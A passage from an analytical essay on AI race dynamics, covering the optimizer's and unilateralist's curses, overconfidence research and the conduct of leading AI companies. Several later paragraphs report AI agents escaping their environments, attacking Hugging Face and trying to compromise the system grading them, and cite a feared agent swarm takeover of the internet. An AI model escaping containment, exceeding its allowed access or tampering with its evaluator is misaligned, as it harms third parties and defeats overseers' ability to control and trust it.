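Suppose each of the five methods in the example has a 50% chance of working, and the ratings differ only because of error. A developer then gives its own method an 83% chance, which is 33 percentage points too high, but underrates a rival's by only 8 points. When there are many methods to choose from, most of the distrust comes from developers overrating their own methods rather than underrating their rivals'.

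James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their simplest case. Someone chooses among three options that are all worth zero, using estimates that are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who picks it is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment grows with the number of options and reaches about 2 standard deviations with 30 of them, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

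The optimizer's curse shrinks if some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler recalculated how fast it shrinks in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), after finding an error in their original simulation.

| Gap between the true values of neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
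| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave the disappointment as only 0.22 when the gap is 1. By the corrected figure, a person can choose the best option nearly three times in four and still overestimate it by about half a standard deviation. Picking the highest-rated option is still the right choice, but the chooser should expect it to be worse than its rating.

A developer can correct for this by moving all its ratings toward the average, and can move them further if it thinks they contain more error. In the example with five methods, moving each rating halfway to 0.5 lowers the developer's rating of its own method from 0.83 to 0.67 and raises its rating of a rival's from 0.42 to 0.46. The developer still rates its own method highest, but relative trust rises from 0.5 to 0.69. This gives it less reason to rush, and the risk from haste in the smooth race falls from 20%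 to about 14%.

Most people don't seem to make this correction. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova, reports four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose. The researchers attribute this to selection rather than to motivated reasoning, in which people talk themselves into a decision. If selection is the cause, people overestimate an option before they have made any choice to defend. The effect is larger when people are less certain what their options are worth, according to The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017). Developers choosing a method for AI systems that nobody has built yet are very uncertain, so the effect should be large for them.

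An inflated estimate also distorts later decisions. In an example from Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a manager who picks the most promising product will probably overestimate demand for it, and will then plan everything else around that estimate. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (2025) adds that overconfident people may commit too much money and staff to their choice, and may stop looking for information too early. For an AI developer, this could mean cancelling research on a backup method because the main one looks good enough.

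### Why the boldest developer acts first

Choosing a method makes each developer too optimistic. When several developers can each deploy a powerful system, the most optimistic one will probably deploy first.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but they judge the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful, one member's mistake is enough to cause the harm. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of members and p is each one's chance of wrongly approving the action.

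Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system ready. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one deploys a system that isn't ready is 41%. This is true even if no developer is selfish or biased. The average of their opinions could be a very good estimate of readiness, because independent errors tend to cancel out, but the first deployment happens as soon as any one developer judges its own system ready.

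Any one member can also block an action that needs everyone. If a pause needs all five developers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause fails 41% of the time.

AI developers probably make correlated errors, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar techniques. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong deployment would be only 10%. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%. Correlation therefore makes a wrong deployment less likely, but when one developer is wrong, it also makes the others less likely to notice and object. At least one of the other four would almost certainly see the problem if errors were independent, but none would if errors were fully shared.

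A developer can allow for the curse by assuming, before it acts, that everyone else has considered the same action and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case where the true value of an action averages zero, and both the true values and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. This works if all the agents follow the same rule. A developer that expects a more careless rival to deploy anyway may decide that it can't keep to the higher threshold.

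The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision of this kind in 1939, when he realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first decided to tell nobody, assuming that scientists elsewhere had probably noticed the same thing. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were likely to be working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

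Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. They also raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that the historical record favours acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little extra boldness did them good. The record is in any case a poor guide to deploying a very powerful AI system, because people could usually reverse or outlive past failures. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is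 worse when an action is irreversible.

### Whether honest developers can keep disagreeing

Developers who know that selection has inflated their confidence could compare notes and try to agree. A 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann suggests that they should succeed. It applies to rational people with the same prior beliefs, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on, the estimates must be identical.

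Suppose two developers both think a method has a 50% chance of working. Each then runs a private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The method passes Developer 1's test, which raises Developer 1's estimate to 80%, and fails Developer 2's, which lowers Developer 2's estimate to 20%. When they share these estimates, each can work out the other's test result. The tests are equally accurate, so the pass and the failure cancel out and both developers return to 50%.

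The theorem depends on the common prior. Bostrom and colleagues report that sceptics have questioned whether it applies to practical disagreements, and they single out this assumption as especially problematic. Suppose instead that Developer 1 initially gives its own method an 80% chance of working, while Developer 2 gives that method 40%. They then share every test result and agree that each test is right 80% of the time.

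| Test results so far | Developer 1's confidence in the method | Developer 2's confidence in the method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| One pass and one failure | 80% | 40% |
| One failure | 50% | 14% |
| Three failures | 6% | 1% |
| Three passes | 99.6% | 98% |

If three good tests give the same result, they nearly settle whether the method works, even for developers who began with different levels of confidence. But if each test is right only 55% of the time, three passes would leave one developer 88% confident in the method and the other 55% confident.

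Alignment methods are closer to this second case, because the most important test is whether a method works on systems far more capable than today's. Developers can only test weaker systems, and must then judge whether the results will carry over. That judgement also depends on their prior beliefs, so they may disagree about what the same results mean. People can be overoptimistic even about capabilities, which are easier to measure than alignment. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could go to war over AI, each believing it had a good chance of winning, partly because AI capabilities are hard to count and assess.

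Different priors also affect how people explain failures. After one failed test, Developer 1 thinks there is an even chance that the method is sound and the test was wrong, while Developer 2 is 86% sure that the method is at fault. Developer 1 has applied the rules of probability correctly to its own starting belief, though an outsider might accuse it of making excuses. Van den Steen derives this pattern more generally, finding that rational people tend to credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside factors.

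A setback that affects every method equally can make developers trust each other less. Suppose a developer thinks its own method has an 80% chance of working and its rival's has a 40% chance. If both methods fail a test that is right 80% of the time, the developer's confidence drops to 50% in its own method and 14% in its rival's. Relative trust, the rival's figure divided by the developer's own, falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If both methods pass instead, the figures become 94% and 73%, and relative trust rises to 0.77.

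A shared failure also makes waiting more attractive if the rival might wait too, so it doesn't necessarily speed up the race. In the extension of Tan's model described earlier, a developer with the original beliefs speeds up out of fear once it thinks its rival is more than 33% likely to deploy. After both methods fail, that threshold rises to 58%.

### Confidence that selection doesn't explain

People may also be more confident than their choices and evidence warrant. Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors, and not all of them lower relative trust.

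In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation from overplacement. A student who thinks they got five questions right when they got three has overestimated their score, and a student who wrongly thinks they did better than their classmates has overplaced themselves. They found that about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation and only about 5% examined overplacement.

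A developer that is equally overoptimistic about every method has overestimated, but its relative trust stays the same. It may still deploy too early because it thinks its system is ready. Only overplacement lowers q. Overprecision, or being too sure that one's estimate is right, makes a developer slow to change its mind about either method.

It is hard to show that people rank themselves too highly, because a majority can reasonably think they are probably above average. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, a law review article, cites a study in which 74% of investment fund managers believed they were above average at their jobs, but that alone doesn't show they were overconfident. Suppose the two worst drivers out of ten have had accidents, and the other eight know only that they have not. Five of those eight are in the top half, so each has a 63% chance of being one of them. Eight out of ten people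 would then be right to think they are probably above average. Developers that have never had a serious accident could reason in the same way.

In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) designed tests that allow for this. In two experiments with easy quizzes, they still found more overplacement than rational judgement could explain. Easy quizzes may be a poor comparison for alignment, which is hard and rarely gives a clear score.

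#### Entering contests of skill

In a 1999 paper, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence leads people to enter crowded markets. Groups of 12 to 16 people decided at the same time whether to enter a market with room for two to eight successful entrants. The successful entrants shared $50, with more going to those who ranked higher, and every other entrant lost $10. So if five more people entered than the market had room for, the group as a whole made nothing.

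The ranking was random in some rounds and depended on each person's score on a quiz or a set of puzzles in others. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, and Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the participants hadn't simply overlooked the competition.

Entry was heaviest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their earnings. They seemed to forget that their opponents had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect".

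The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among people who run AI companies. Executives know far more about their rivals than the students did, and investors check their plans before funding them. But reference group neglect could affect experts more than students, because experts have spent their careers being better than most people around them, and a leading researcher who founds a company will compete with other leading researchers.

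*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about who founds AI companies. People who expect to succeed are more likely to try, so founders tend to overestimate their chances. The essay claims that some people already worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence would be hard, and that none of them founded OpenAI. It also describes how brilliant people become attached to a favourite solution, as the chemist Linus Pauling did when he promoted large doses of vitamin C against diseases including cancer and heart disease.

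This argument comes from critics of the industry, who present their account of the founders' psychology partly as a guess, but the selection effect is plausible. If people's estimates of the chance that alignment will succeed ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and only those above 0.7 started companies, the founders' average estimate would be 0.85 instead of 0.5. That optimism would make them too willing to deploy, but it would lead them to distrust each other only if they were more optimistic about their own methods than about anyone else's.

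#### Feeling morally superior

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), the psychologists Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay had about 270 people rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and say how desirable each trait was. The traits concerned morality (such as honesty), sociability or competence.

People can have good reasons to rate themselves above average, since they know more about themselves than about strangers. Tappin and McKay therefore estimated how much of the difference between people's ratings of themselves and of the average person was reasonable, and how much was inflation. Nearly everyone inflated their moral qualities, and inflated them more than their other qualities.

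There is no objective measure of how moral the participants were, so these results depend on how the researchers separated the reasonable part from the rest. The participants also compared themselves with an average person, not with a particular rival whose conduct they had observed. Still, something that affected nearly everyone in the study probably affects people who run companies too.

A developer that feels morally superior to its rivals might expect them to take less care, or might object to their winning, which would raise its enmity. The feeling wouldn't directly lower q, because q compares methods at equal care. Each of two altruistic developers could believe it is the responsible one, even if they agreed on every technical question.

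#### Cheating for other people's benefit

People may also find it easier to break rules when they can tell themselves that others will benefit. In *Self-Serving Altruism?* (2013), Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely paid participants according to how many puzzles they claimed to have solved, so they could cheat. In three experiments, people cheated more when others also gained, and more still when there were more beneficiaries. They also seemed to feel less guilty about cheating when others benefited.

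This result needs support from other researchers, because Gino and Ariely co-wrote a different paper on dishonesty that a journal retracted in 2021 over fabricated data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in other studies. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) found a similar pattern with a different design. Pairs rolled dice in private and earned money if they reported the same number. They reported matches about 82% of the time, while honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time.

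The two experiments suggest that a belief in serving others can weaken a person's objections to dishonesty. They don't show that altruistic executives lie about safety. The participants told small lies for small sums, with little risk of getting caught, while a company has auditors, lawyers and staff who may object. Still, a developer convinced that the world needs its method might count an ambiguous test result as a pass, or leave an awkward one out of a report, which would give its rivals good reason to trust it less.

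### Telling knowledge from selection

None of this proves that any particular developer is overconfident. Some alignment methods must be better than others, and a developer that has worked on one for years may know things about it that outsiders don't. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, when the real differences between options are large, a person who picks the option they rate highest nearly always gets the best one and is hardly disappointed.

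A developer that merely chose its method can sound as sure as one that knows its method is best. If five developers each claim that their own, different method is the best, at least four of them are wrong. Inside knowledge doesn't settle who is right. Studying a method closely should make a developer more certain how good it is, but the developer may find that it is worse than it thought. If developers who look more closely at their own methods nearly always come away more impressed, something other than evidence is probably affecting their judgement.

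#### Track records

One way to find out is to compare a developer's past predictions with what happened. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gives the example of generals who say their battles have a 70% chance of success, and who should win about 70% of them if they are good judges. Friedman explains that this comparison seldom works in national security because important events are rare, officials seldom put numbers on their uncertainty, and many of the most important judgements are secret. Researchers often study students or members of the public instead. The Good Judgment Project, for example, collected nearly a million forecasts about international politics from thousands of people it recruited.

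AI developers face the same obstacles in predicting whether a method will work on a very powerful system, because that hasn't happened yet. But they can make many smaller predictions, such as how often a new model will break a given rule, or whether testers will find a serious flaw within a month of release. Even twenty such predictions, each made with 90% confidence, would be informative. A developer whose confidence was justified would get about 18 right, while one that was right only 70% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of getting 18 or more right.

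The predictions should cover rivals' models as well as the developer's own, because relative trust depends on both. A developer might judge its own systems accurately but consistently underrate everyone else's. Success at small predictions would still be limited evidence that a developer can judge far more capable systems, since nobody knows whether the skill carries over.

#### Outside tests

An independent evaluation can show how much of a developer's confidence comes from selection. Suppose a developer rates its own method at 0.83 when the average for all methods is 0.5, and evaluators who had no part in the choice then rate it using fresh evidence. If they also rate it at about 0.83, the developer probably had real knowledge of the method's quality. If they rate it at 0.5, the developer just picked the method it overrated most. A rating of 0.67 would suggest that half the method's apparent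 advantage was real.

The result of a single comparison could be due to luck, so the evaluators would need to do this for several methods. Developers could do part of it themselves by having one team choose a method using half of the tests and another team judge it using the other half. Fresh evidence matters more than who collects it, although outsiders have less reason to want a particular answer.

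More of a developer's own data may not help as much. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* shows that when people combine several sources of information, they give the most weight to the sources they consider most precise. They tend to have overestimated the precision of those sources, for the same reason that developers tend to overrate their favourite method. This makes them too sure of their conclusions, and their overconfidence tends to grow as they gather more data. A developer that relies mainly on its favourite safety tests could therefore become more confident with every test without becoming more accurate.

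#### Confidence after failures

If a developer is 80% confident that its method works and accepts that a test is right 80% of the time, one failed test should reduce its confidence to 50%, and a second to 20%. A developer that is still 80% confident after two failures must either think the tests are worthless or be ignoring them. If it thinks they are worthless, it shouldn't treat passing them as evidence for its own method, or a rival's failures as evidence against the rival's.

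Van den Steen finds that blaming failures on bad luck hinders learning, even among people who reason correctly from their own priors. Whether experience corrects overconfidence also depends on the kind of work. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) models people who work harder when they are more confident. If they believe that effort reliably improves results, they lose overconfidence faster than underconfidence and end up underconfident on average. If they believe instead that more effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident on average.

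Alignment research could resemble either case. A team that fixes known faults in an existing model can expect clear feedback, but a team that relies entirely on a new method for a much more powerful system can more easily blame a poor result on luck. That excuse is easier to make after a failure than before one, so a developer that wants others to trust its judgement can state in advance which test results would lower its confidence, and by how much.

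## What the leading AI companies have said and done

No company publishes an estimate of how likely a rival's alignment method is to work, so outsiders have to infer from companies' conduct how much each trusts its own method over its rivals'. That conduct could reflect distrust of other methods, a desire for profit, or a belief that if the company stopped, someone worse would take its place.

A developer that distrusts other developers' alignment methods has a reason to found its own company rather than join an existing one. It would likely race hardest against the rival it trusts least, and slow down if good evidence showed that the rival's method was as safe as its own. A company that wants profit would likely release products when customers will pay for them and keep its safety promises while doing so costs little revenue. A developer that mainly fears a rival would take its place if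 it stopped would likely refuse to stop alone but ask for rules that bind every developer, including itself.

These predictions overlap. A rich company may want binding rules because they would help its profits, since it can pay for audits that a start-up can't afford, and a reputation for care can attract customers and staff. The most informative acts are therefore those in which a company gives up something it couldn't expect to recover.

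### Why the founders started new companies

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is an early version of the replacement argument. Altman added that the new project would "aggressively support all regulation", which is what someone who fears replacement should do.

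Altman's email didn't say what was wrong with Google's way of making AI safe. Another message from the same litigation suggests that the founders worried more about the power that success would give a developer. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". He shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one, but objected that Musk's plans for OpenAI could give Musk the same power. Proof that DeepMind's alignment method worked wouldn't have settled either worry, so in the race models' terms this was enmity rather than low relative trust.

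Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a November 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, didn't claim to have a better alignment method, though Amodei's explanation sounds like distrust. It said nobody knew how to make very powerful systems "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless", and planned for alignment proving easy, hard or impossible. Anthropic said it built advanced models itself because the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers needed such systems to study.

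Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders hoped to lower the risk from every company's models by showing that careful practices were possible and letting competition spread them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

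The race models leave out the possibility that a developer could make its rival more careful by setting an example, without having to beat it. Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He was writing years after Anthropic's founding and less than two weeks after the company sold shares to the public, so his account isn't neutral evidence of what the founders thought in 2021.

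The founders of two later companies came closer to saying that their approach was safer. When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders in June 2024. They planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and argued that having a single product would free the company from short-term commercial pressure. Neither company yet had a system on which anyone could test its claim.

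Musk, Amodei and Sutskever all helped build OpenAI before starting rivals to it, as we would expect if they distrusted OpenAI. But founders also get control and a large share of any profits, so starting a company is weak evidence about their motives.

### From a promise to pause to a call for everyone to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

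Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that more flexible responses replaced the old trigger. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

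*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, published the same day, argues that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

A developer that fears replacement would make its restraint depend on what its rivals do, but so might one that keeps promises only while they are easy to keep. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, critics of the industry complain that even Anthropic, which many people consider the most careful developer, changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them.

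However, Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to a later statement by Amodei cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise very critical of the company. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic revealed in April that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A profit-driven company might also have hesitated to release such a model, since victims of an attack could have blamed the developer.

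In early June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It offered to pause only if its competitors did too. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise that Anthropic would never have to honour, since at least one competitor was bound to refuse. The Next Web set the call alongside Anthropic's confidential filing for a stock-market listing on 1 June and its release on 9 June of Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The new model topped every major benchmark.

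That criticism of the promise is fair, since Anthropic could make it without giving anything up. It applies less to a request for laws, which would bind the company even if it no longer wanted them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for governments to have the power to stop or discourage the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, though it also warns against overly broad regulation.

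### The July attack and the pauses that followed

In July, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents during a cybersecurity test. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their closed environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

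OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and slowed other development, including work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Altman told reporters that the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because any company whose software had broken into other firms would need to find out why before continuing. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

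In the same month as the attack, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people eventually signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if necessary, rather than asking for a pause. Their reason was that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

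In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, meaning slower improvements in capability so that safety work can keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The 2023 calls for a slowdown had made little sense to him because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argued that even an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the risk.

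His rivals answered quickly. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for an industry body. That body would test models before release and might later coordinate a slowdown.

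These endorsements were easy to give, and they didn't all support the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could choose not to deploy what it produced. Withholding models would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

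Governments were less receptive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to the essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

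Later in September, OpenAI paused again after an agent escaped from a training environment. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models, a step it says came "at a real competitive cost". It hasn't said how large that cost was. As before, OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own.

### New products, a stock-market listing and another delay

The companies kept releasing products after their leaders agreed that the race should slow down. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists several from the following weeks. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. Google announced an AI agent for office work the next day.

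Releases like these are consistent with Amodei's essay, in which he asked for slower progress at the frontier, not fewer products. A cheaper small model adds little to the most advanced capabilities, but it earns money that can pay for the next large model, so it may still speed up the race.

In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, particularly on whether federal rules would override state ones. A company that wanted only to stop a more dangerous rival from replacing it would have no obvious reason to weaken state safety laws, though it might want one national standard instead of fifty. The leak alone doesn't show Anthropic's motive. Amodei has since written that federal law should be "a floor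 rather than a ceiling" that states can go beyond in most areas.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

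The company also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 other employees. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait longer, about 60 to 90 days.

A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who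 would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### How much the restraint cost

Anthropic's six-week delay is probably the best test of its motives so far, because the company says it didn't delay to repair a failure. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead.

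The delay looks smaller beside Anthropic's overall speed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held for a year and Anthropic lost six weeks of it completely, the company would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual loss is smaller, because Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research during the delay.

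Outsiders also can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when its protections are good enough. The company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, which listed it as a business risk. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably did happen, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. That legal risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay.

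Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but funds that track a major share index had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. If investors welcomed the delay, it would be weaker evidence of altruism, because a company that gains from looking careful might delay for that reason alone.

Amodei asks the law to impose a waiting period four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. A developer that feared being replaced by its rivals would behave this way, since it would accept much more delay if they had to accept it too. A critic could read the same figures as evidence of how little delay Anthropic will choose for itself.

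Some critics see the requests for regulation as commercially motivated. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to protect itself from competitors. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's policy work as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The two leading companies could also benefit from any slowdown that kept the others from catching up.

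In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges accusations of regulatory capture and answers that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI rules is public. The details of a law would be a better test, since a rule that applies only to the most powerful models falls mainly on the companies asking for it, while an expensive licence for every developer would fall hardest on small ones.

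New York legislator Alex Bores says that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, but this doesn't explain why it opposed the audits. A company could have good objections to a particular bill, but if it wants rules for everyone, it should say what it would accept instead.

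Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a consistent record. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He also finds that both companies have given outside evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Still, OpenAI promised this access within a day of Anthropic, which gives some support to Amodei's claim that good practices spread by competition.

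### Whether distrust of methods drives the race

The companies' public statements contain little direct evidence that they distrust each other's alignment methods. When Amodei explains why Anthropic can't simply stop, he mostly talks about authoritarian states, whose values he rejects. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. That uncertainty is about how much care rivals take, not whether their methods would work if they took equal care.

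OpenAI has offered to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity indicates how capable a model is, but in theoretical models of AI races where capabilities are known, learning that the race is close can make it more dangerous. An altruistic developer that doubts OpenAI's alignment method would need evidence about how well aligned its models are, which perplexity doesn't measure.

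Outsiders have been more willing to quantify distrust. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about the delay, one commenter suggests that Anthropic might expect AI to go well 80% of the time if it moves quickly, but only 60% of the time if another company does. The commenter argues that, on those figures, stopping alone would be a mistake. The relative trust is 0.75, which leads to an 11% risk from haste in the smooth race.

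The extension of Tan's model adds a condition to the commenter's argument. If Anthropic has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rivals have 60%, fear of catastrophe favours speed only if Anthropic thinks its rivals are more than 50% likely to go ahead when it waits. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the chance of disaster below 1% if his own company reaches superintelligence first. If he gave the others a 60% chance of avoiding it, the threshold would fall below 2.5%, and hardly any promise from a rival could persuade him to wait. Both sets of figures are guesses by outsiders, and Amodei hasn't published his own.

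The first commenter also suggests that Anthropic slowed down because Chinese companies were falling behind. If so, Anthropic eased off when the rivals it trusted least became less of a threat, as we would expect if distrust were driving the race. But a profit-driven company would also feel less pressure if its competitors fell behind, and Amodei objects to Chinese leadership in AI because of the Chinese government, not because of any company's alignment method.

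The response to the Hugging Face attack fits an altruistic race better. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He could have presented the attack as proof that OpenAI's methods were worse than his own. In the extension of Tan's model, a setback for every method gives altruists more reason to wait if their rivals might wait too. The leaders of several competing companies called for restraint soon afterwards. But the attack had also made new regulation more likely, and companies that expect regulation have a commercial reason to help write it.

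### People who disagree within one company

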